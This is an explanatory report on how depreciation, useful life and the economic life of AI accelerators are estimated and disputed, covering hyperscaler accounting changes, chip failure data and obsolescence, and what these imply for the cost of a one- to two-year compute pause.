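# Depreciation and the economic life of AI accelerators: what they add to the cost of a compute pause

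## What are depreciation and economic life, and what kind of pause is meant?

Depreciation is the accounting practice of spreading the cost of a long-lasting asset over the years its owner expects to use it. The most important assets in AI data centers are accelerators, chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle). Other buyers, often using borrowed money, include neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting accelerators to others. Accelerators are rarely used alone, so the cost of one here includes its share of the server and of the network that links it to other chips.

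Investors disagree about how long an AI chip remains profitable to run. The answer also affects the cost of a compute pause, a proposal from the AI safety debate to switch off most of the world's AI computing for a year or two. A chip that is switched off for two years earns nothing in that time and may still lose value. The cost to its owner depends partly on how many profitable years the chip had left.

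### Spreading the cost

If a company counts the whole price of a machine as an expense in the year of purchase, its profit looks too low that year and too high in the following years, when the machine brings in revenue at no apparent cost. Depreciation avoids this by spreading the expense over the years the machine is in use. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the accounting rules that companies follow in most countries outside the United States. Its *International Accounting Standard 16 Property, Plant and Equipment* defines depreciation as the "systematic allocation" of an asset's cost, less its residual value, over its useful life.

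Useful life is how long the company expects to have the asset available for use. Management estimates it from experience with similar assets. Residual value is what the company would get for the asset today, after selling costs, if the asset were as old and worn as it will be at the end of its useful life. For many assets this is close to zero, and accountants then ignore it.

The company must also choose a depreciation method. Straight-line depreciation charges the same amount every year. Other methods charge more in the early years or in proportion to the machine's output. Under any method, the asset's book value at a given date is its cost minus the depreciation charged so far and any write-downs.

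Depreciation is not a cash payment. The company spends the cash when it buys the machine, and the yearly charge only determines which year's profit bears the expense. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, recalls that in 1986 Warren Buffett worked out what a business really earned for its owners by taking reported profit, adding back depreciation and similar non-cash charges, and subtracting the spending the company needed to hold its competitive position. A company that borrowed to buy its chips does pay cash each year, but it pays the lender on the loan's schedule, which need not match the depreciation schedule.

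### The example chip

All the arithmetic uses one hypothetical chip. It cost $40,000, has a six-year useful life and no residual value, and is now two years old. Straight-line depreciation is $6,667 a year, so its book value is $26,667. It earns $12,000 a year after running costs. The table compares it with the same chip given a three-year useful life.

| | Six-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
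| Yearly depreciation | $6,667 | $13,333 |
| Book value after one year | $33,333 | $26,667 |
| Book value after two years | $26,667 | $13,333 |
| Book value after three years | $20,000 | $0 |
| Yearly profit on $12,000 of net cash, before interest and tax | $5,333 | –$1,333 |

The cash is the same in both columns, and changing only the assumed life from six years to three turns a profit into a loss. The large cloud companies assume lives of up to about six years, while their critics allow up to about three. Rajgopal cites an estimate by the investor Michael Burry that overlong assumed lives will lead the largest technology companies to understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

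The price in the example is a round number, but it is realistic because it falls between the costs per chip of two Nvidia systems. The first uses the H100, the chip behind much of the AI boom of 2023 and 2024. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) put the full cost of a server with eight H100s at about $250,000 for a typical hyperscaler, including storage and networking, or about $31,000 a chip. Their figure for the GB200 NVL72, a newer system that packs 72 chips into a rack, is $3.9 million, or about $54,000 a chip.

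The $12,000 is less certain. It is based on the owner renting out the chip for roughly 6,100 of the 8,760 hours in a year, at $2.35 an hour, and spending $0.40 an hour to run it. That gives $11,895, rounded up. The rent comes from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which reports $2.35 an hour for one-year H100 contracts in March 2026. The hours amount to 70% of the year, roughly in line with the 71% utilization rate that the research group Epoch AI uses to calculate the energy bill of a large AI data center, though power drawn is not the same as hours rented.

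The $0.40 is an assumption. Electricity for the chip alone would use about 7 cents of it, at Epoch AI's average power price and with its allowance for cooling and other overheads. The rest has to cover space, repairs, staff and power for the server's other parts.

The $12,000 is a rough illustration, and nothing below depends on its exact value. It combines an H100's rent with a price well above what Patel and Nishball report for an H100 in 2025, although they also note that H100 servers had become cheaper over the preceding eighteen months, so a chip bought earlier may have cost more. Rents also change a lot over time. By SemiAnalysis' index, the same one-year contract fetched only $1.70 in October 2025, and at that rent the example chip would bring in a little under $8,000 a year.

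The example shows why the dispute is about more than bookkeeping. At $12,000 a year, the chip takes forty months to earn back its $40,000 price. If it stopped earning after three years, its owner would be $4,000 short, whatever depreciation schedule the owner used.

### What a chip is worth, and for how long

Book value is a poor guide to what anyone would pay for the chip. American accounting rules describe depreciation as "a process of allocation, not of valuation", as quoted in a guide by the accounting firm PwC. Under those rules, a company may not raise a chip's book value because its market price has gone up, and it keeps charging depreciation even when the chip would sell for more than its book value. International rules let a company carry equipment at a regularly updated market value if it can measure that value reliably.

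Market value, which accountants call fair value, is the price the chip would fetch in an orderly sale today. Economic depreciation is the actual fall in that price over a period. Suppose a buyer would pay $20,000 for the example chip when it is two years old. Its economic depreciation so far is $20,000, but the six-year schedule has recorded only $13,333. The chip's book value is therefore $6,667 above its market value under the six-year schedule, and $6,667 below it under the three-year schedule. Rajgopal treats a large gap between book and market value as a warning sign, but cautions that the market for used AI chips is thin and that shortages and gluts move its prices, so a single price can mislead in either direction.

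In American national statistics, depreciation means a decline in value due to wear and tear, obsolescence, accidental damage and aging (Katz 2008, *Accounting for Obsolescence*). Obsolescence is especially important for chips. It is the value an asset loses because something better or cheaper has become available, and a machine can lose value this way even if it works perfectly.

Economists have long disagreed about which of these losses count as depreciation. According to Katz, Friedrich Hayek wanted to include obsolescence that an owner could foresee. John Hicks agreed but excluded unforeseen obsolescence, and he treated the value a machine loses while idle as a capital loss rather than depreciation. The distinction matters for measuring national income, but it matters much less to an owner of idle chips, who loses the same amount either way. Economic depreciation here therefore means the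 whole fall in market value from any cause, including idleness.

Economic life is the period during which an asset earns more than it costs to run, counting as a cost what its power and space could earn in a better use. The example chip has running costs of $0.40 an hour, so its rent could drop by more than four-fifths before it no longer covered them. But if the data center has no spare electricity, and a newer chip in the same slot would earn much more from the same power, the old chip's economic life may end well before that point. Changes in demand can also lengthen economic life. SemiAnalysis argues that the rise in rents in early 2026 lengthened it for existing chips, because they will bring in cash for longer before their owners need to replace them.

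Useful life and economic life can legitimately differ. Under the IASB's standard, if a company habitually sells its equipment early, the equipment's useful life is shorter than its economic life. In an example from PwC, a company buys equipment for $32,000 and depreciates it over ten years to an expected sale price of $2,000, so its book value after four years is $20,000. The company then changes its products and will need the equipment for only twelve more months, after which it expects to sell it for $5,000. Someone could still use the equipment profitably for another six years, but the company must charge the remaining $15,000 as depreciation over those twelve months. The dispute over AI chips is about the opposite possibility, that companies have assumed useful lives longer than the chips' economic lives.

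A good deal of money hangs on the answer. Epoch AI has modeled the yearly cost of a data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment, owned by an American hyperscaler. If the equipment lasts seven years, the cost comes to about $7 billion a year. If it lasts three, the cost is about $13 billion. (These totals include power, buildings and a return on the money invested, as well as the equipment itself.)

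### Two kinds of pause

The most relevant proposal for a pause here comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. His post *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), published on 5 January 2025, asks what regulation would make sense if AI turned out to be very dangerous and superhuman systems were perhaps five years away. His first answer is legal liability for the harm that AI systems cause. He would go further only if liability seemed too weak, by building the capability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment, to give humanity more time to prepare.

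Buterin points to existing ideas for carrying this out, such as hardware registration and location verification, and then sketches a more ambitious one. Manufacturers would fit industrial-scale AI hardware with a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would be the same for every device, so nobody could authorize one data center without authorizing them all. Consumer hardware would be exempt. Buterin expects that merely having such a switch would do developers little harm. He calls both liability and the switch stopgaps, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

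The figure of 90 to 99 percent describes the world's computing as a whole, but a company whose accelerators all carry the trusted chip would lose the use of all of them, since the signatures allow no partial exemption. Accelerators made before the scheme began would not carry the trusted chip, so governments would have to idle them in some other way, such as by inspection or legal order. The example chip is already two years old and might well be one of these older accelerators.

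The switch affects chips that are running but does not slow the design or manufacture of the next generation, and the remark about laptops is based on the assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper. But a government that wanted to stop AI progress for two years might also want to stop progress in chips. These two kinds of pause would affect a chip owner differently, so they need different names.

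An idling-only pause switches off existing accelerators while companies keep designing and making new generations. When the pause ends, the example chip is four years old and may compete with one or two generations of better hardware, perhaps already stockpiled and ready to install. A pause with a generation freeze also stops the release of new generations. The chip is still four years old when it is switched back on, but nothing on sale is more advanced than what was available when it was switched off. Factories could keep making chips of current designs during such a freeze.

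If a new chip's economic life keeps running during a pause, two idle years use up a third of a six-year life or two-thirds of a three-year life. The loss could be much smaller under a generation freeze if chips reach the end of their economic life mostly because better ones arrive. In that case, the freeze would reduce losses most for owners of short-lived chips.

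## What useful lives do the large cloud companies assume, and why are they disputed?

Most of the large cloud companies now spread the cost of a server over five to six years. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, writes that lives of three or four years were once common and that all five hyperscalers have since lengthened theirs, most of them more than once. The table lists the main changes from 2022 onwards, with the effect each company expected or reported for the first year.

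| Company | Start | Assumed life | First-year effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2022 | Servers from 4 to 5 years, networking from 5 to 6 | Depreciation $3.6 billion lower, net loss $2.8 billion smaller |
| Amazon | January 2024 | Servers from 5 to 6 years | Depreciation $3.2 billion lower, net income $2.5 billion higher |
| Amazon | January 2025 | Some servers and networking from 6 to 5 years | Depreciation $1.4 billion higher, net income $1.0 billion lower |
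| Microsoft | July 2022 | Servers and networking from 4 to 6 years | Operating income $3.7 billion higher (forecast) |
| Alphabet | January 2023 | Servers from 4 to 6 years, some networking from 5 to 6 | Depreciation $3.9 billion lower, net income $3.0 billion higher |
| Meta | January 2025 | Most servers and networking from 4–5 to 5.5 years | Depreciation $2.92 billion lower, net income $2.59 billion higher |
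| Oracle | 2023 | From 4 to 5 years, now reportedly 6 | – |
| CoreWeave | – | 6 years, under its loan agreements | – |

The Amazon and Meta rows come from the wording of annual reports, collected in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Parker, in *The Useful Life Question*, takes the Microsoft and Alphabet figures from the companies' own announcements. Oracle's figures are less certain. The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025) cites a filing for the change to five years, but Parker has only press summaries for the six-year figure. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026), CoreWeave's six years is a term its lenders accepted, with no resale value assumed at the end. CoreWeave may use a different useful life in its accounts.

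The effects on profit are large enough for investors to notice: Meta's change in 2025 was worth $1.00 a share.

Amazon is the only company in the table that has shortened its useful-life estimate after lengthening it. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attribute the shorter life to the "increased pace of technology development, particularly in the area of artificial intelligence". A year earlier, Amazon had expected the change to lower 2025 operating income by about $0.7 billion, counting only the equipment it already owned. Including equipment bought during 2025, the extra depreciation came to $1.4 billion.

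Amazon also decided, mostly in the last quarter of 2024, to retire some servers and networking equipment early. It took a charge of about $920 million that quarter and expected about $600 million more in 2025, for the same stated reason. The company did not identify the machines, so the charges are weak evidence about AI chips. Together they are also only a little over 1% of the original cost of Amazon's servers and networking equipment. That cost was $113 billion at the end of 2024, according to edgar.tools (2026), a site that extracts data from company filings.

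The hyperscalers have changed their useful-life assumptions little since early 2025. In a list that Hudson Labs compiled from recent filings, the hyperscalers' latest changes are Amazon's cut and Meta's extension, while smaller companies such as Fastly and DigitalOcean have lengthened their assumption from five years to six. The list is incomplete, however. CTech, an Israeli business news site, reports that Meta has extended the useful life of some servers that do not handle AI work to seven years.

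On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would extend the useful lives of its data centers and office buildings from 15 to 25 years. The change does not apply to the chips inside. Microsoft expected it to add very little to operating income in the coming fiscal year. The larger effect is on reported capital spending, because more of its future data center leases will fall into a category that the company excludes from that figure. On the same call, chief financial officer Amy Hood described processors and GPUs as "short-lived assets" and said they made up roughly two-thirds of the quarter's $41 billion of capital spending.

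### Burry's accusation

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused the hyperscalers of stretching these schedules to inflate profits, calling the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion over 2026 to 2028, and that Oracle would overstate its 2028 earnings by 26.9% and Meta by 20.8%. He assumes that Nvidia now replaces its chips so quickly that each generation has an economic life of two or three years.

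Others had made the argument before. Roytburg (2025), in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*, interviewed Jim Morrow of the investment firm Callodine Capital, who finds the timing of the extensions perverse. He argues that companies have assumed hardware will last longer even though Nvidia has shortened the gap between generations, which should make it obsolete sooner. The analyst Richard Jarc goes further and puts the true economic life at one or two years. Jarc answers the objection that customers still rent three-year-old H100s by arguing that a few companies are subsidizing the computing with investors' money, so the demand may not last.

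Chris Brightman, an investment manager whose argument Fortune (2026) summarizes, proposes treating an asset as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its cost of capital and the yearly depreciation of its purchase price. But yearly depreciation depends on the disputed assumption about the asset's useful life. The example chip's $12,000 a year fails the test on a three-year schedule, where depreciation alone is $13,333 a year. On a six-year schedule it passes, unless the owner needs a return of more than 20% on the $26,667 still on the books.

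Brightman's test also counts money the owner has already spent, which matters when judging whether the chip was a good purchase but not when deciding whether to keep it running. A chip that never earns back its price can still be worth running for years. Rajgopal separates the two questions because a company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still have made a bad investment in it.

### How a small difference grows

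A simple example shows how a total as large as Burry's can arise. Suppose a company buys $6 million of chips in its first year, $12 million in its second, $18 million in its third, and so on. It expects no residual value and charges a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase. It assumes the chips will last six years, but they last only three.

| Year | Purchases | Six-year charge | Three-year charge | Understatement |
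|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| 5 | 30 | 15 | 24 | 9 |
| 6 | 36 | 21 | 30 | 9 |

In year four, for example, the company charges a sixth of the $60 million it has spent so far. A three-year schedule would charge a third of the $54 million spent in the last three years. Over years four to six the company understates depreciation by $26 million in all.

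The understatement persists because the company's chip purchases keep growing, so each year the longer schedule postpones more expense than comes due from earlier years. If the company had bought a steady $6 million of chips every year, the understatement would have peaked at $3 million in year three and disappeared by year six, when both schedules charge $6 million.

The total also depends heavily on the useful life the critic assumes. The understatement over years four to six is $8 million if the chips last five years, $17 million if they last four, and $35 million if they last two. Each year of difference in the assumed life therefore changes the total by about a third of the original $26 million. The understatement is even more sensitive for a younger fleet. In the company's first two years, a two-year life would give exactly double the understatement of a three-year life, because no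 chip has yet outlived either schedule.

That matches an estimate The Economist published in September 2025. According to Roytburg, the magazine found that three-year lives would cut the five companies' yearly pre-tax profit by $26 billion, or about 8%, and that two-year lives would double that reduction. Burry's total averages nearly $59 billion a year. Much of the difference may arise because his total covers later years, when the fleets will be larger.

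If three years is the right life, Burry's $176 billion is not inflated, and spending since November 2025 would probably support a higher figure. In the small fleet, the $26 million understatement is 29% of the $90 million that the company spends over the same three years. At that ratio, $176 billion would correspond to about $610 billion of purchases. Two-thirds of Microsoft's latest quarterly capital spending, kept up for three years, would come to about $330 billion for that company alone, though some of it would go on ordinary processors. But this calculation assumes a three-year life and is not evidence for it. The ratio also changes with the pattern of growth, and Parker advises against adopting Burry's figures without a model that matches each company's purchases to its own schedule.

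### The companies' defense

Nvidia responded to the criticism of its customers' accounts the same month with a memo to Wall Street analysts. Usvyatsky (2025), in *Depreciation of GPUs*, reports that the company rejected Burry's claims and any comparison with the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Nvidia argued that its customers depreciate the hardware over four to six years because they have seen it stay in use that long, according to CNBC, as cited in National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025). Nvidia has an interest in defending long useful lives, since a chip that lasts longer is worth more to its buyers. The experience it cites is also of older chips, sold when new generations came out less often, while the critics are concerned with what happens now that they come out faster.

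The argument had changed little a year later. Rajgopal reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal replies that the fact that an old chip still works does not prove that the accounting is right.

The accountants' more careful defense is that useful life depends on a company's own plans, so two companies can give the same machine different lives without either being wrong. Usvyatsky mentions that they might do so because chips that train models around the clock may wear faster than chips that answer users' requests, and because good cooling may prevent some failures. Cooper therefore sees no proof of manipulation in Meta lengthening its useful lives in the same month that Amazon shortened some of its own.

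Parker is more concerned about this. Both companies carried out formal studies, had access to the same public evidence about AI hardware, and satisfied their auditors. If their fleets are broadly similar, Parker argues, the difference in reported profit comes from the flexibility of the estimate rather than from economics. The companies could settle much of this by publishing their findings, and Parker wants them to disclose their methods and evidence, including resale prices and what work they expect older chips to do once newer ones arrive.

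Cooper also argues that residual value narrows the gap. If a company plans to sell the $40,000 example chip after three years for $15,000, its yearly charge is $8,333, much closer to the $6,667 of a company that keeps the chip for six years. At an expected sale price of $20,000, the two charges are equal.

This is correct as accounting, but it is a weaker answer to Burry's complaint. If new generations make a chip nearly worthless within three years, nobody will pay $15,000 for it, and the three-year charge rises back towards $13,333. The residual value narrows the gap only if the chip still has much useful life left, which the critics deny. Resale prices can test that, though a company such as Meta, which never sells its chips, may get more value from using them than a buyer would pay.

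Cooper also argues that mistakes eventually become visible. A company that has assumed too long a life must later shorten it and charge more each year, or take a loss when it retires equipment early, as Amazon did, and managers have to explain either to investors. Under American rules, a change of estimate affects only current and future charges. If the owner of the two-year-old example chip now decides that it will last five years in all, the remaining $26,667 is spread over the next three years, and the yearly charge rises from $6,667 to $8,889. If the owner decides that it will last only three, the whole $26,667 is charged in the coming year, twice the yearly charge if the owner had assumed three years from the start.

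This may not happen soon. The company with the growing fleet above could keep understating depreciation for as long as its purchases kept rising. After six years its books would show $70 million of chips, against $34 million on a three-year schedule, and the $36 million difference would still have to come out of later profits. Growth can also make a correction hard to notice. According to Hudson Labs, depreciation and amortization at Amazon's cloud business rose from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $7.3 billion a year later. Next to that rise, the $1.4 billion that the shorter life added over the whole of 2025 is easy to miss. Cooper also concedes that companies may leave losses on early retirements out of the adjusted profit figures they prefer to present.

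Some of the cost has not yet reduced profit, because companies start depreciating equipment only when they put it into service. At the end of 2025, Amazon had $72 billion of construction in progress. Meta had $51 billion, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* (2026), and Alphabet had $79 billion of assets not yet in service, also according to edgar.tools. These sums include buildings. Morrow told Roytburg that $35 billion of GPUs waiting for electricity means a billion dollars of depreciation every month. That figure implies a life of about three years and describes a loss of market value. The accounts will show no depreciation on the chips if they have never gone into service.

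As for fraud, Usvyatsky explains that a company whose estimate turns out wrong has to correct its past accounts only if the estimate was unreasonable given what it knew at the time. Usvyatsky adds that when the companies lengthened the useful lives of their servers between 2022 and 2024, they were mostly making estimates for servers as a class, in data centers that often ran largely on ordinary processors. They kept applying the same lives as AI chips took over more of the fleet. This seems a fairer complaint than Burry's, because the companies may have had good evidence for a six-year life when they chose it, and been slow to check whether it still held for different machines. Usvyatsky expects the companies that still use six years for GPUs to shorten that life, as Amazon did.

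### Length or pattern?

A third group thinks that six years may be about right, but that it is a mistake to charge the same amount each year, as straight-line depreciation does. Zeoli (2026) argues in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that the chips physically outlast even the six-year schedules but earn far more when they are new. Straight-line depreciation is a convention, and National Law Review notes that American rules allow any systematic and rational method, including one that charges more in the early years.

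Sum-of-years-digits is a common method of this kind. For a six-year life, the owner adds the numbers from one to six, which gives 21, and charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21. The table applies this method to the example chip, except that the chip's annual earnings after running costs now start at $18,000 and fall by $3,000 each year, instead of staying at $12,000.

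| Year | Net cash | Straight-line charge | Profit | Sum-of-years-digits charge | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18,000 | $6,667 | $11,333 | $11,429 | $6,571 |
| 2 | $15,000 | $6,667 | $8,333 | $9,524 | $5,476 |
| 3 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $5,333 | $7,619 | $4,381 |
| 4 | $9,000 | $6,667 | $2,333 | $5,714 | $3,286 |
| 5 | $6,000 | $6,667 | –$667 | $3,810 | $2,190 |
| 6 | $3,000 | $6,667 | –$3,667 | $1,905 | $1,095 |

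The chip's total profit is $23,000 under either method. Straight-line depreciation reports $19,667 of that in the first two years and then shows losses in the last two, although the chip is still bringing in cash. Under sum-of-years-digits, profit is about 37% of net cash every year. That share is constant only because the example's invented earnings fall in the same proportions as the depreciation charges. Real rents don't fall so regularly, and they rose in early 2026. Still, the table shows how a company with mostly young chips could choose the right useful life and report inflated profits under straight-line depreciation.

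If the growing fleet kept its six-year life but switched to sum-of-years-digits, its depreciation over years four to six would rise by about $14 million, more than half of the $26 million that a three-year straight-line schedule would add. So someone who thinks chips last six years can still accept a good part of Burry's complaint about profits.

The pattern of earnings also affects what a pause would cost. Suppose an idling-only pause switches off the two-year-old chip for two years, and its earning power keeps falling while it is off. If the chip had four years left at level earnings of $12,000 a year, the owner would lose half of its remaining cash. With the falling earnings in the table, the owner would lose the earnings from years three and four, which are $21,000 of the remaining $30,000, or 70%.

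Cooper's own worry about timing concerns equipment whose parts have different useful lives. The international standard, IAS 16, requires a company to depreciate each significant part over its own life, as an airline might do with an aircraft's airframe and engines. American rules, which the hyperscalers follow, do not require this. Cooper thinks early depreciation on AI infrastructure may well be too low as a result.

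To see why, suppose that half of the example chip's $40,000 pays for the accelerator, which lasts four years, and half for its share of the server and network, which last eight. The average life is six years, so a single schedule charges $6,667 a year. Separate schedules charge $5,000 for the accelerator and $2,500 for the rest, or $7,500 a year for the first four years. The single schedule therefore charges too little in the early years, even though the average life is right. When the owner replaces the accelerator after four years, $6,667 of the accelerator's cost is still on the books under the single schedule, and the owner must record it as a loss.

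The example works only if the owner can put a new accelerator into the old server and network. If each generation needs its own racks, cables and cooling, all the parts reach the end of their economic life together, and depreciating them separately makes no difference.

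## Do accelerators wear out, or are they overtaken by better ones?

An AI chip might last only two or three years, either because it breaks down or because better chips make it unprofitable to run. If a pause switches the chip off, physical wear mostly stops, but obsolescence continues for as long as better chips keep arriving.

Critics often cite both causes together. Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years and attributes this to physical wear and rapid obsolescence. There is good evidence that better chips reduce what an old one can earn, but the claim that chips wear out within three years rests largely on one anonymous remark.

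### Where the three-year claim came from

The remark became widely known in October 2024 through Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, published on the news site Tom's Hardware. Shilov reported a social media post in which a pseudonymous investor called Tech Fund relayed the view of an unnamed AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to Shilov, cloud companies keep their GPUs busy 60 to 70% of the time, and at that rate a GPU survives one or two years, or three at most. Shilov could not verify who the architect was, but found the claim plausible because modern data-center GPUs turn 700 watts or more into heat. TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) repeated the claim on 31 October.

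Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, went back to the original post and found milder wording. The architect described constant heavy use "for a year or two" and then said "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". Later accounts seem to have turned the year or two of heavy use into a lifespan. Goedecke suspects that the quote comes from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour for interviews, which gives them a reason to sound confident even about things they have not measured.

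A Google spokesperson called the claim inaccurate in Network World's *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?* and said the company's experience with Nvidia GPUs was consistent with industry standards. Google has its own interest in long-lived chips, but Network World also found no data-center customers complaining of early failures.

### How often chips fail

Shilov supported the architect's claim with figures from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 405B language model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, of which it attributed 148 to faults in the GPUs or the links between them and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Scaled up to a year, those 220 faults come to about 9% of the chips, and Shilov extrapolates to about 27% over three years. (The article also gives the 148 faults as 30.1% of all interruptions, which would be only 126. That would lower the yearly rate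 to about 8%.)

A fault in one chip can stop a training run that uses thousands, but engineers can often clear the fault by restarting the machine. The 9% is therefore an upper limit on the rate at which chips failed permanently in those 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, about three-quarters of the chips would survive three years at that rate.

Accelerators can log many serious errors while few need replacing. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports errors and replacements on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In 895 days, Delta's 448 A100s, the generation before the H100, logged 14,821 serious errors, and operators replaced four chips that would no longer start up. In 146 days, its 608 H100s logged 1,821 errors, and operators replaced two. At those rates, operators would replace about 0.4%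 of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s a year.

Six replacements are too few for a precise estimate. Only two were H100s, so the true H100 replacement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's chips were also used less heavily than a cloud company's. Utilization was about 51% for the A100s, and only about 20% for the H100s in an early period of their use.

Cui and colleagues found one possible weak point in the newer chips. When a row of an H100's memory goes bad, the chip can switch to a spare row. Delta's H100s have 2.4 times as much memory as its A100s but the same 512 spare rows. An H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once every ten years of running time, compared with once every 32 years for an A100. Eight times in the 146 days, an H100 had no usable spare row left for a repair, which never happened to the A100s. Both of the replaced H100s had memory faults.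 Running out of spare rows is a form of wear, so replacement rates could rise as H100s age.

Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran a much larger fleet from 2018 to 2024. Its operator, OLCF, equipped it with 27,648 V100s, the generation before the A100, but the laboratory's *GPU Memory Corruption Analysis* (2021) covers 27,756. If the 108 extra chips were all replacements, they came to about 0.4% of the fleet, though some may have been spares. Oles, Schmedding and colleagues report in *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* that the most disruptive memory errors on Summit were rare but always ended the running job. Here too, a failed job did not necessarily mean that the chip had failed permanently.

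The best evidence for early failure comes from an older Oak Ridge machine, Titan. At first Titan failed less often than its operators expected. In the second half of 2015, its third year, it began to lose several nodes a day, each with one GPU, and the losses accelerated through 2016. Oak Ridge, Nvidia and the manufacturer Cray found that the failures depended on temperature and age. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analyzed more than 100,000 GPU-years of data from Titan's 18,688 GPUs, during which Oak Ridge had to rework the machine three times. They too found that reliability depended on how well the machine removed heat.

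Goedecke reads the survival rates off a chart in that study. Titan's cabinets held three cages of GPUs, with cold air rising from below. In the bottom cage, more than 95% of the GPUs survived three years. After six years, more than 90% survived in the lowest positions, but only a little over 60% in the highest. Titan shows that a GPU fleet can have serious trouble within its accounting life, and that a failure rate from a fleet's first year or two, such as Delta's for the H100, can understate later failures. Even so, most of the GPUs in the bottom cage lasted twice as long as the architect's maximum.

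GPUs seem able to last for years under heavy use. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that the French supercomputer Jean Zay uses its GPUs intensively for five to six years, then moves them to lighter work for several more. During the intensive period, they are busy 85 to 94% of the time. That rate is well above the 60 to 70% that supposedly wears out a GPU within three years, although a chip can be busy without running at full power.

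Cloud companies make similar claims. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, as Goedecke reports. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites the research firm Alpine Macro, which says that Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization. Neither statement includes the number of chips that failed. Goedecke adds that Amazon could have been replacing failed A100s with unused ones it had in stock.

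Retirement dates give another rough guide to how long accelerators stay useful. Microsoft's Azure cloud withdrew its K80 and P100 machines in September 2023, about nine and seven years after Nvidia launched those chips. It withdrew its main V100 machines in September 2025, about eight years after that chip's launch. Azure began renting out these chips some time after their launch and may have scrapped many before the final date, so the average machine was in service for less time than this. But customers were evidently still using some of them after six years.

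### Does a switched-off chip age?

A stored chip ages very little, because the main wear processes need electric current or heat. Switching it on and off may do more harm. The graphics-chip analyst Jon Peddie told Network World that the resulting temperature changes damage a chip's connections, and Cui and colleagues mention the same cause for some of the errors in which a computer loses contact with its GPU.

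During a two-year pause, an idle chip would cool once and warm once, while a working chip heats and cools as jobs start and finish. The bigger physical risks are probably damp, corrosion and stagnant coolant in the surrounding equipment, which an owner can reduce by draining the cooling loops and keeping the building dry. Some chips would no doubt fail to restart, but an idle chip should come out of a pause with nearly all the physical life it had when the pause began.

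### How a better chip lowers an old one's earnings

Some critics accept that the hardware lasts. Brightman, the investment manager whose argument Fortune summarizes, thinks that AI hardware still loses its value over about three years. Customers pay for computing work, such as training a model or answering a million questions, and most don't care which chip does it. If a new chip does three times as much work as an old one and costs twice as much to buy and run, its owner can sell the work for a third less and still cover the cost. Once enough new chips are on the market, the price of the work falls to that level. The old chip does as much work as before but earns a third less rent.

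This happens gradually, because some tasks gain more from new hardware than others. Analysts at SiliconANGLE (2025) expect chips to spend one or two years training the most advanced models, two more years running finished models for users, and a fifth year or longer on less demanding work. They reject a life of two to three years, but expect Nvidia's faster releases to shorten accounting lives from six years to five. Ma reports Alpine Macro's view that a larger number of old chips can often replace the newest ones for answering users' requests.

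Alpine Macro also argues that better software has made the A100 two to three times faster than it was at launch. But software gains raise an old chip's earnings relative to newer chips only if they speed up the old chip more. If they speed up both equally, the price of the work falls and the old chip is no more competitive than before.

### How fast chips improve

Nvidia's specifications give a rough measure of progress. The table shows the peak speed of three generations in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training.

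| Chip | Introduced | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Power | Speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 W | 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 700 W | 1.41 |
| GB200, per GPU | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 W | 2.08 |

Speed per watt rose by about 80% from the A100 to the H100, and by nearly 50% from the H100 to the GB200. By Patel and Nishball's figures, a GB200 costs about 1.7 times as much as an H100 with its share of the server, so speed per dollar also rose by about 45%, or 20% a year over two years.

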